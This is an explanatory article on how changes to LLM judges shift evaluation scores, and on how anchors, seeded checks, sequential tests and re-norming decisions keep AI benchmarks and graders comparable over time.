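All five changes were larger than chance would explain. One Sonnet update made scores more generous and the next made them much harsher, so the direction was unpredictable even within a model family. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' average would have fallen by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, with no change in their writing. Sunkavalli reached all the judges through one company's servers, so the changes may come partly from the software that runs the models.

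After Sonnet 4, one of the study's judges, had marked the Portuguese essays, the provider classed it as a legacy model and cut off access, so it never marked the English ones.

### Predictions that failed

Sunkavalli registered several predictions before collecting the data, including that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Some pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was between judges who differed by 0.029 in the agreement statistic, and chance could produce differences of up to 0.107. Real effects smaller than that remain possible.

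Another prediction was that new versions would change severity but not agreement, so a developer who tracked only agreement would miss the change. In four of the five pairs, agreement changed too. Tracking agreement can therefore reveal that the grader has changed, but not whether scores have gone up or down, or by how much.

The study also found little evidence that averaging several runs makes a judge as accurate as a trained rater. One or two runs were enough for a stable score, but further runs didn't bring it closer to the human score. The best judge matched or beat the trained raters' accuracy on only one of the four English essay sets.

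It is unclear whether AI judges or human raters show more halo, the tendency of an overall impression to influence the separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. An initial comparison suggested that AI judges showed more halo than trained raters, but when Sunkavalli compared AI judges and people on the same essays, the judges showed less. In a smaller test, requesting each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

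### What anchor essays can repair

The simplest correction is to subtract a judge's average error on anchor essays that people have scored. Sunkavalli tested this on essays not used to calculate the correction, but these tests were not among the registered ones.

| Anchor essays | Typical error, averaged over judges |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 points |
| 30 | 162 points |
| 100 | 160 points |

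Ten anchor essays are enough for most of the possible improvement, because an average can be estimated from few observations. More essays can't remove the remaining error, which comes from disagreements about individual essays and from flaws in the human scores. Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a typical error of 243 points. Removing its entire 189-point severity would still leave an error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Linear equating with 100 anchors lowered the average error slightly further, to 154 points, while a curved conversion raised it to 178 because it fit chance patterns in the anchors.

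The error that remains after correction matters when a cutoff decides who passes. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before correction. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong by the human standard, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make such decisions unassisted.

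Correcting each version separately worked well for group averages. With 100 anchors, it reduced the false 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing on average, though any one correction had a margin of error of about 13 points.

Detecting a change takes relatively few essays because both versions can mark the same ones. A sample of 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four larger changes at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100. If the difference between two versions' scores for an essay has a standard deviation of 50 points, the average difference has a standard error of 11 points over 20 essays and 5 points over 100.

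### Origin, order and resolution

Subtracting an average difference assumes that the new judge ranks answers much as the old one did. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested that assumption with judges that score research proposals. They describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of the proposal, such as its soundness and novelty, and w holds their weights. The offset b moves all the totals up or down, and the function g turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can differ in w, b or g. Changing b moves the scale's origin but keeps the proposals in the same order. Changing the relative weights in w can alter that order. If g becomes nearly flat, the scale loses resolution, and different proposals get the same score.

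Suppose the old judge weights soundness and novelty equally. One proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 5 and 7, so both score 6. The new judge gives soundness twice the weight of novelty, which makes the scores 6.7 and 5.7. No formula can convert an old score of 6 into both numbers. Converting it to 6.2 could still get the average right, but it would give equal scores to two proposals that the new judge scores one point apart.

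The study used 348 proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions, with reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Forty-eight of them served as anchors: 12 without known flaws ("clean"), 12 with serious flaws, and 24 ordinary ones. The judges were an old and a new model from each of three open-weight families. Because anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models, Zhang and Yang could be sure that only the version changed. The table gives the shifts, measured in standard deviations.

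| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Share of the top 30% replaced | Pairs tied under new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The Mistral average doesn't show that the new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. The model still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects separated flawed anchors from clean ones better than the old version's did, so only the final score had become uninformative. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same model gave a normal range of scores when it reviewed code. Whether a judge works therefore depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

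Gemma's scores shifted little on average, but they changed more for weak and strong proposals. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. It was probably the better judge, since its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other judges in the study. An improvement in a judge can therefore make its new scores incomparable with the old ones.

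Some turnover in the top 30 percent is random. When Zhang and Yang ran the same Qwen version twice, 24 to 29 percent of that group changed, so the new version accounts for only part of the 37 percent. In all three families, though, the rankings from the old and new versions matched less closely than the rankings from two runs of either version.

A newer model might give different scores because it knows more. To test this, the researchers gave the older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This barely narrowed the gap between the versions' scores, and a list of irrelevant facts narrowed it slightly more. The first list covered only about 5 percent of the flaws that reviewers had found, so better information might still have helped.

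### Why converted scores still differ

Zhang and Yang then tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight line fitted to 24 anchors. For Qwen, the line overshot and left a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it failed completely because the old judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope.

Fitting the line to 80 ordinary proposals instead usually removed about 80 percent of Qwen's average gap, but only about 25 percent of Gemma's. Even a line fitted to all the proposals reduced the variation in individual gaps by less than 8 percent. Qwen's gaps from two separate runs correlated at only 0.25, so much of this variation was random. Gemma's correlated at 0.81, so the new judge consistently scored particular proposals differently.

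A conversion is therefore good enough for comparing group averages if the change mainly shifts all scores by the same amount. It is less suitable for decisions about individual answers. It also can't update a selection of the top 30 percent, because any conversion that keeps the old scores in the same order leaves the same proposals at the top.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before relying on it. The test takes about 200 calls. The anchors should come from the same kind of work the judge will grade and include known good and bad examples. The checks run in the order of the table, because calibration can't help a judge that gives everything the same score.

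| Change | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of the new scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Order | The two versions agree less about the ranking than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore the old work with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10 percent of accept-or-reject decisions | Calibrate using the anchors |

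The thresholds are provisional. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and finalized the rule only after seeing much of their data, so the rule's success on the three open-weight families is weak evidence. They later applied the resolution and origin thresholds, unchanged, to two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. Under the rule, both pairs should be calibrated.

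In a test on 220 other proposals, the two GPT versions disagreed on 33 percent of accept-or-reject decisions. Calibration reduced this to 19 percent, but nearly one decision in five still depended on which version made it.

The test for a change in ranking order needs more work. On the anchors, the two GPT versions' rankings agreed at 0.85, where 1 means identical, while each version agreed with itself at 0.89 or 0.92. Taken literally, the table would require rescoring, but Zhang and Yang recommended calibration for this pair. All three open-weight families would fail the same test. Almost any new version will rank some answers differently, so a developer should decide in advance how large a drop in agreement matters.

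Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on ordinary proposals, while the GPT pair's was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on ordinary proposals. A set with many deliberately good and bad examples is useful for detecting a breakdown, but its average may not match that of everyday work. The size of a correction should come from a random sample of the answers the judge will grade.

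### Upgrades that don't improve accuracy

Developers may accept a break in the scale because they expect a newer judge to be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested that expectation with 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, using four collections of answers with human labels. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one showed a reliable gain, on two of the collections. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 46 to 62 percent.

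None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant difference, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. The collections had between 200 and about 2,000 examples, so small gains could have gone undetected. The benefit of a larger model depended on the task. From the smallest Qwen3 judge to the largest, accuracy rose from 46 to 68 percent on LLMBar but fell from 78 to 77 percent on PandaLM, another set of pairs.

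A judge that only picks the better of two answers has no severity, but it can favour whichever answer comes first. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and the newest MiniMax judge changed 14.7 percent. A majority vote over several runs of one judge barely helped, because the runs tended to make the same mistakes. With the smallest Qwen3 judge, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

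### Making the switch

A developer should start comparing the old and new judges while the old one is still available. Both should grade the same saved answers, called anchors, at least twice each, with the same prompt and settings. The repeated runs show how much scores vary without any change of version. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 anchors for a healthy judge, but Sunkavalli's results suggest that 100 is safer if a small shift would matter. Experts should score the anchors too, because comparing the judges only with each other can't show which is more accurate.

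Suppose the company whose assistant averaged 6.8 in March and 7.4 in September had changed judges in between. It has kept all the answers, so it can have each judge grade both sets.

| | March answers | September answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| New judge | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The measured improvement is 0.3 with either judge, and the new judge's leniency accounts for the rest of the apparent 0.6. The company can subtract 0.3 from the new judge's averages to continue the old series. If the improvement were 0.1 with the old judge and 0.5 with the new one, no fixed correction would reconcile them. The old judge might have reached its ceiling, or the new one might give higher scores for something irrelevant, such as length. The company would need the experts' scores to find out which.

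If the new judge distinguishes fewer levels of quality than the old one, the company should keep the old one, or try another prompt or model and repeat the audit. If the new judge ranks the answers differently and experts prefer its ranking, the company should regrade the old answers with it. Regrading is much cheaper with LLM judges than with people. ETS rescored about 500 people's answers per form because human marking is slow and expensive, whereas Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460. A company can often afford to regrade its whole archive, so it doesn't need to convert old scores to the new scale.

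When regrading is impossible, the company has to calibrate. It should link each new judge directly to the same expert-scored anchors to avoid a chain of conversions. Those anchors also need new answers from time to time, because stronger models produce work unlike anything in the original set.

The record should include the date of the switch, the exact versions of both judges, the prompt, the settings, both judges' anchor scores, and any conversion with its margin of error. It should also include the raw outputs and how the software handles verdicts it can't read. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairs of judges debated before deciding, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the software had counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A, and the researchers hadn't saved the raw outputs, so they couldn't tell how much of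 the gain came from the debate.

When the company charts scores over time, it should end the old judge's line at the switch, start a new line for the new judge, and show both judges' scores for the answers they both graded.

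## Watching a grader between revisions

A company that plans to switch judges can compare the old one with the new one first, but it can't do that when a provider changes the model behind the same name. Suppose the average score of the assistant's live conversations falls from 7.4 in September to 7.1 in November. An update may have made the assistant worse, the judge may have become stricter, or customers may have started asking harder questions.

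A larger share of hard conversations can lower the average score even if the assistant handles every kind of conversation as well as before. If 20 percent of conversations are hard and average 6.0, and the rest average 7.5, the overall average is 7.2. If the hard share rises to 40 percent, the overall average drops to 6.9.

The company can narrow down the cause by keeping a set of old answers for the current judge to rescore and a set of old questions for the current assistant to answer again.

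| What changed | Old answers, scored again | Old questions, answered again | Live average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | moves | moves | moves |
| The assistant | steady | moves | moves |
| The customers' questions | steady | steady | moves |

The pattern is this clear only if one thing changes at a time, and chance can move any of these averages a little.

### Hidden checks on human raters

Exam programmes monitor their raters by mixing answers with known scores into the live work. In the procedure McClellan (2010) describes in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, experts pick answers that clearly illustrate each score level, and at least two of them verify each score independently. Raters don't know which answers these are, so the check captures their normal behaviour. After a wrong score, a scoring leader talks to the rater and reviews more of that rater's work. Raters who don't improve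 have to stop scoring.

English exam boards call these answers seeds. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that they typically make up about 5 percent of an examiner's work. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that an examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to pause for retraining, and that the board may correct the examiner's earlier marking. Pearson's scoring platform can also temporarily lock a rater out after too many misses.

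Seeds also show whether examiners as a group mark too severely. In 2015, examiners gave the expected mark to 94.7 percent of about 2.2 million physics seeds. The remaining marks were split almost evenly, with 59,683 too low and 56,758 too high. Physics is a favourable case because most questions carry few marks and have a clear answer.

When many raters miss the same seeds, the instructions may be at fault. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details. The revised version called for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes like this improved agreement between raters by up to 30 percent.

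An exam board has to watch many examiners, each of whom can drift separately. An LLM judge is like a single examiner who marks everything. An unannounced change to the judge can affect every score at once, but one set of seeds is enough to check for it.

### A test that allows constant checking

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adapts seeding to LLM judges. The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of answers, the anchors. The judge scores them too, and the average gap between its scores and theirs becomes the baseline.
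2. After every fifth live answer, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
3. A running test compares the new gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if the judge has become stricter or more lenient.
4. Another running test raises an alarm if the judge's scores for live answers fall.
5. A rule uses the timing of the two alarms to decide whether to blame the judge or the product.

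The anchor test works like a series of bets. It starts with a pot of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies the pot by

1 + λ(q − g)

Here q is the baseline gap and g is the new one, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The bet size λ may depend only on earlier results. The pot grows if the judge has become stricter, and a second pot with the sign reversed grows if the judge has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and the expected multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of any one pot ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent, however often someone looks. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten pots, so an alarm at 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10 percent, the level Li chose.

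Suppose the judge becomes stricter by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lowers the rescaled gap by 0.06. With λ set to 1 and no random variation, the pot grows by 6 percent per anchor and passes 100 after 80 anchors, or 400 live answers.

An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level is designed to be run once. Over 27 independent runs, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to 75 percent. Li repeated such a test after every anchor, using a moving window of recent results. When nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm on 75 percent of streams, compared with 3 percent for the betting test. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

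### Blaming the judge or the product

A stricter judge lowers the live scores as well as the anchor scores, so the product alarm may go off first. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of live answers after a product alarm. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or during this wait, the rule attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product when the wait ends. With a wait of 300 answers, if the product alarm goes off at answer 700 and the anchor alarm at answer 900, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the anchor alarm came at answer 1,100, the rule would already have attributed the change to the product.

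Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 answers, with every change starting at answer 300. The answers came from two collections with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistant responses) and TL;DR (summaries). The table shows the results with 200 anchors.

| What happened | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent version change, blamed on the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
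| Worse product, blamed on the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change, false alarm from the betting test | 3% | 3% |
| No change, false alarm from repeated ordinary tests | 75% | 67% |

The version change replaced one Gemini model with another that was slightly more lenient. The product alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it. The perfect result on HelpSteer2 therefore mainly shows that the anchors can detect a small change. Detecting it took a median of 498 live answers. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 answers, the method caught only 4 of 60 version changes.

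The stricter prompt is a better test of the rule because it pushed the live scores down. With a wait of 50 answers, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs, and with a wait of 300 it did so in 10. A longer wait delays the decision but didn't reduce the number of real product faults the method found.

In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse. The rule still counts "judge" as the right verdict, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. A company that gets this verdict should therefore recalibrate or replace the judge and then check the product again. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, since the method missed 17 of the 60 product faults on HelpSteer2. All the changes in these tests were sudden, and a slow drift could be harder to catch.

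### What fixed anchors miss

The anchor average can hide a change that affects only one kind of work. If a judge becomes 0.2 stricter on programming answers, and those answers make up a tenth of the anchors, the average moves by only 0.02. The change would be easier to detect with a separate test for each topic, but each test would have fewer anchors and need a higher alarm threshold.

A more serious gap is that anchors contain only old answers, so a judge can score them exactly as before and still misjudge an answer unlike any of them. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, describes two AI agents that handled the same retail customer requests. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1 percent of the time and the one built on GPT-4o 62.0 percent, as measured by the final state of the shop's database. But GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, put the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points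 ahead.

The shop's policy barred agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Every Claude conversation contained such turns, while fewer than half of GPT-4o's successful conversations did. The judge cited such turns in 31.7 percent of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations. The judge may have been right about the rule, but the database check measured only whether the agent had completed the request.

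If the shop had replaced its GPT-4o agent with the Claude one while all its anchors were GPT-4o conversations, the live scores would have dropped and the anchor scores would have stayed the same. Under the timing rule, the shop would have blamed the product, even though the new agent completed more requests.

An unchanged judge can also make a new version look better than it is. Jiapeng Li had three judges compare 20 pairs of successive coding agents. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's scores indicated a clear improvement that software tests could not confirm. The judges tended to accept more failed code from stronger agents. Other studies similarly found that judges were less accurate on stronger models' answers.

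Correcting the judge with error rates from the previous version usually made these comparisons worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of the old version's correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. If the judge accepts a share a of the new version's answers, the standard correction estimates its success rate as

(a − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60)

Suppose the old version is right 55 percent of the time and the new one 60 percent, but the judge now accepts 70 percent of wrong answers. It accepts 76.5 percent of the old version's answers and 82 percent of the new one's, a difference of 5.5 points that happens to be close to the true 5. The correction puts the new version at 73 percent, a gain of 18 points, because dividing by 0.30 more than triples the effect of the judge's new leniency. In the study, this kind of correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

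### When the cases change and the judge doesn't

Yitao Li uses "judge drift" for a change in the judge itself. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term when an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Rescoring old anchors can't detect this second kind of drift, because neither the anchors nor the judge has changed. Only comparing the judge's scores with people's scores on recent cases can show whether they still agree.

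Kleinkop and colleagues tested repeated repairs to a judge that scored online shopping conversations from 1 to 5. Each stream had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of scores changed abruptly after turn 214. A program rewrote the judge's prompt at six scheduled points, using the human scores collected by then.

In one set of runs, a method that rewrote only the scoring rubric had cut the judge's typical error to 0.37 points before the change, 58 percent below the original prompt's. Just after the change, the error rose to 0.66, 12 percent above the original prompt's, and by the end it had fallen to 0.52. The rewritten rubric may have fitted the earlier conversations too closely, though the experiment can't confirm this.

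Rewriting the rubric whenever recent errors were high worked better than rewriting it on a fixed schedule. With a window of 20 turns and a sensitive trigger, the error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But the program immediately received a human score for every turn. Most companies get human scores for only a small fraction of their conversations, often late, and their raters don't always agree.

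*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collects fresh human labels to evaluate the LLM judges that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. During online tests, people reviewed about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on newly added titles. The sample included explanations that the judges had rejected. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct.

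A judge triggers an alert when its rate of agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the human raters' average. If three raters match the majority label on 96, 92 and 88 percent of cases, their average is 92 and their standard deviation is 4, so the judge needs at least 84 percent to avoid an alert. In a harder week with raters at 94, 84 and 74 percent, it would need only 64. The rule avoids penalising a judge for cases that people also find hard, but it becomes very lenient when one rater does badly. Three raters are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

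No alert went off in a five-week test, so Netflix hasn't yet seen how the system handles real drift. The reviewers noticed problems that the agreement figures could miss, such as explanations that compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judges.

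### How many anchors to keep

For a single planned check, the current judge scores each anchor again and the company averages the differences from the earlier scores. If d is the smallest shift worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the number of anchors needed is

n ≈ 7.84 (s / d)²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of size d with a test at the 5 percent level. The average difference has a standard error of s / √n, and a shift counts as detected when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To be detected 80 percent of the time, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, or 2.80 in total, and 2.80² is 7.84.

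On the Brazilian essay scale from 0 to 1,000, detecting a shift of 20 points when the spread is 70 takes 7.84 × 3.5², or about 96 anchors. Detecting a shift of 10 points takes about 384, because halving the shift quadruples the number of anchors needed. With only 48 anchors, the company would miss a 20-point shift about half the time.

Judges that only pass or fail an answer need more anchors. When Jiapeng Li had the same judges score the same code again later, they repeated 88 to 92 percent of their verdicts. If a tenth of verdicts flip at random, s is about 0.32, and detecting a 5-point change in the pass rate takes about 314 anchors.

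The formula covers one check, but twelve independent monthly checks at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years. To keep the yearly risk near 5 percent, the company can run each check at about the 0.4 percent level, which raises the number of anchors needed in the 20-point example from 96 to about 168. If it wants to check after every answer, it should use a running test like Yitao Li's.

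The company can detect a shift by subtracting the judge's old scores from its new scores on the same anchors. Human scores would cancel out in that subtraction, so the company needs them only to tell whether the judge has become more accurate.

### Wear and replacement

Seeds become less useful when examiners recognise them. Rhead and colleagues point out that an examiner who has received feedback on a seed may remember the right mark when it comes up again, so marking looks more consistent than it is. The expected mark may also be wrong when most examiners choose a different one. A board should investigate such seeds, but removing every seed with a high failure rate would make the marking look better while weakening the check.

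Anchors can leak into an LLM judge even though it normally keeps no memory between calls. A later version may have been trained on them if they were public. The company may also adjust the judge's prompt until the judge does well on the anchors, and a good result is then weak evidence of how well it grades other answers. The company should therefore keep the anchors out of prompt development. Netflix adds its weekly samples to the data it uses to improve its judges, but draws a new sample for the next week's check.

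Even secret anchors become less useful as the assistant's answers change. The correct scores can change too. McClellan gives the example of whether Pluto is a planet, where a new definition can make a right answer wrong. McClellan also notes that seeds are usually few and deliberately clear-cut, so they don't show how raters handle borderline cases. A company can address this by adding some randomly chosen ordinary answers that several people have scored.

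Replacing all the anchors at once would break the comparison with earlier scores. Yitao Li recommends refreshing anchors periodically but leaves open how best to do it. One option is to replace one batch at a time and keep the rest, much as exam boards carry some questions over from one form to the next. A company could keep 128 anchors in four batches of 32 and replace the oldest batch every quarter with recent answers. Consecutive quarters would then share 96 anchors, enough for the 20-point check above.

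At each replacement, the company should check the judge on the 96 anchors that will stay before recording the new batch's baseline. Otherwise, a recent change in the judge could go unnoticed and become part of that baseline. Experts should score the new batch mixed with some older anchors whose earlier scores they can't see, to check whether their own standards have changed.

After a year, none of the original anchors remain in use, so a comparison with the first quarter depends on a chain of four links. If the links' errors are independent, the standard error is about 14 points, compared with about 7 for a single link. The company can avoid relying on the chain by saving the retired batches and having the current judge score them once a year.

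A running test must restart with a new baseline whenever the anchors change, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the yearly risk at 10 percent over four quarters, the company can allow 2.5 percent in each, which raises the alarm threshold from 100 to 400. In the earlier example, where the pot grew by 6 percent per anchor, the alarm would then sound after 103 anchors instead of 80.

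## Deciding when to re-norm, revise or retire

When monitoring shows that a test or grader has changed, its owner has to choose between new norms, new questions, a different pass mark and a different test. The choice depends first on what people compare the scores with.

### Current models or a fixed standard

Relative scores suit a customer choosing between the models on sale. The customer wants to know which assistant writes the best summaries and doesn't need a definition of a good enough summary. Re-norming does no harm here because only the current ranking matters.

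But a relative score can't show whether any of the models is good enough. If five assistants refuse between 70 and 85 percent of dangerous requests, the top-ranked one still helps with 15 in every 100.

Decisions about safety need a fixed standard. Some AI developers set danger thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stricter safeguards or hold a model back. Suppose a developer tests models on 100 tasks from hazardous laboratory work. In the first year, the models complete 40 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer sets its threshold two standard deviations above the average, at 60. A year later, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is unchanged. If the developer re-norms the test, the threshold moves up to 80. A model that completes 70 tasks is now under the threshold, though it would have been well over it a year earlier. Re-norming subtracts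 the average rise in dangerous ability from every score, so the threshold can no longer detect that rise.

Timmerman and colleagues distinguish between setting a cut score at a percentile of the reference population, as in the example, and tying it to an outside criterion. For a danger threshold, the criterion might be whether people can complete the hazardous work with the model's help. That evidence is expensive to collect. Without it, the choice of a fixed threshold is partly a guess, but the threshold still shows when models pass a known level of performance.

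A fixed threshold also makes a low ceiling less of a problem. A test whose hardest tasks lie just above the threshold can't rank the strongest models, but it can show that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer should choose mostly tasks about as hard as the threshold, because they give the most information about the decision.

### Models as a population, and tests made for people

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that no one has settled what the population of language models is. Researchers don't even agree whether a model is one individual or a population, since its answers vary with the persona in its instructions. The models also change so quickly that a representative sample may be impossible to define, in which case evaluators will need methods that don't depend on one.

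A company can still report a relative score honestly by listing the comparison group. "Better than 14 of these 20 models, tested on September 1" gives a model's rank within that list, not among models in general.

Sühr and colleagues object mainly to the other obvious comparison group, people. In their view, a language model's score on an intelligence or personality test is as meaningless as a heart rate monitor's reading from a robot arm, until someone shows that the test measures the same trait in models as in people.

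Their example from personality testing shows how easily a model can resemble people by accident. Many questionnaires word some questions in reverse, so that agreeing with one raises the score and agreeing with another lowers it. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore scores near the middle of the scale. In one reference sample, people's averages were also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the model's scores look human even though they don't reflect a personality.

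Sühr and colleagues warn that reports of models taking the bar exam encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented, though this doesn't prove that exam results misled the lawyers. The incident does illustrate why a pass may mean less for a model than for a person. People who know enough law to pass rarely make up cases, so the exam doesn't need to test for this.

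One reply is that a benchmark can be useful without measuring a human trait. Sühr and colleagues credit Hardt with the argument that benchmarks drive progress by ranking methods reliably. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, accuracies changed but the models kept their order. Sühr and colleagues accept this, but add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Commercial language models seldom are.

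Their objection is weaker against a fixed standard that concerns the task itself. If the question is whether a model can write working attack software, it doesn't matter whether it does so through anything like human intelligence. Evaluators still have to show that success on the test predicts success outside it, and they can't rely on studies of people for that evidence.

### Five choices

| Choice | When it fits | What remains comparable |
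|---|---|---|
| Keep the test | Anchor scores are steady and results still support the decisions people make | Everything |
| Re-norm it | The comparison group is out of date, but the questions and grader still work | Raw scores, and standings after conversion |
| Equate a new form | Questions have leaked, drifted or become too easy, but the same ability still matters | Scores after conversion, within its margin of error |
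| Reset the passing standard | New evidence shows that the old pass mark is too low or too high | Scores, but not pass and fail decisions |
| Retire it | The test no longer measures anything its users need | Only the old results among themselves |

*Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* shows why outdated norms don't always require a new test. It quotes the International Test Commission, which calls a test obsolete when, among other things, its content or norms no longer serve its purpose. The researchers judged the Indian norms for Raven's, a picture-based reasoning test, obsolete for most Indian children. But among children in government schools, Raven's scores correlated at 0.27 with scores on a memory task, so the researchers kept the questions and set out to make new norms. The correlation is modest support for keeping the test, though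 it suggests the scores weren't random.

Resetting a passing standard is a separate decision from equating. Equating keeps an ability of 0 on the Rasch scale of the US nursing licensing exam at the same level from year to year. Every three years, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing reviews whether the exam's passing standard is high enough for safe practice. In 2013 it raised the standard for registered nurses from −0.16 to 0. The weakest passing candidate's chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 rose from 46 to 50 percent.

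A developer can reset a danger threshold in the same way if it learns something new about harm. A trial might show that novices succeed with help from a weaker model than expected. But the threshold shouldn't be raised just because the average model has improved.

Retiring a benchmark can be a sign of progress. Akhtar and colleagues note that when a benchmark is valid and the best models score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. They recommend revising or expanding the benchmark when the models tie because it isn't precise enough to separate them. Even a mastered test has some use for detecting faults, because a new model version that fails questions all its predecessors answered correctly probably has a fault.

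### What the testing Standards require

The main American rules for test developers are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and NCME publish them jointly, and the current edition dates from 2014.

The Standards set no maximum age for a test. Under Standard 4.24, which Maglione, Rodin and Kjer quote in *When Should I Update to the New Revision of a Test?*, developers should revise a test when new research, changes in its subject or new conditions of use may make interpretations of its scores less valid. A test that remains useful doesn't need replacing "simply because of the passage of time", but its developer and publisher have to watch for changes and amend, revise or withdraw it when necessary. A publisher that supplies norms must also renew them often enough to keep interpretations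 accurate, and tell users how a revision affects the scale and the comparability of scores.

Test users who keep using an old version after a newer one appears must also provide evidence that the old one is as appropriate for their purpose. Maglione and colleagues, who work for the test publisher Pearson, report that psychologists informally agree they should switch within a year. If AI developers had the same duty to provide evidence, a company that kept quoting an outdated benchmark would have to justify doing so.

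Cronje, Watson and Stroud (2022), in *Guidelines for the Revision and Use of Revised Psychological Tests*, found little guidance on how to carry out a revision, so they wrote 23 guidelines and had seven practitioners review them. They recommend that publishers revise a test early if much of its content becomes public, write down the reasons for major decisions, and use several methods to compare the old and new editions. These recommendations apply almost unchanged to AI benchmarks.

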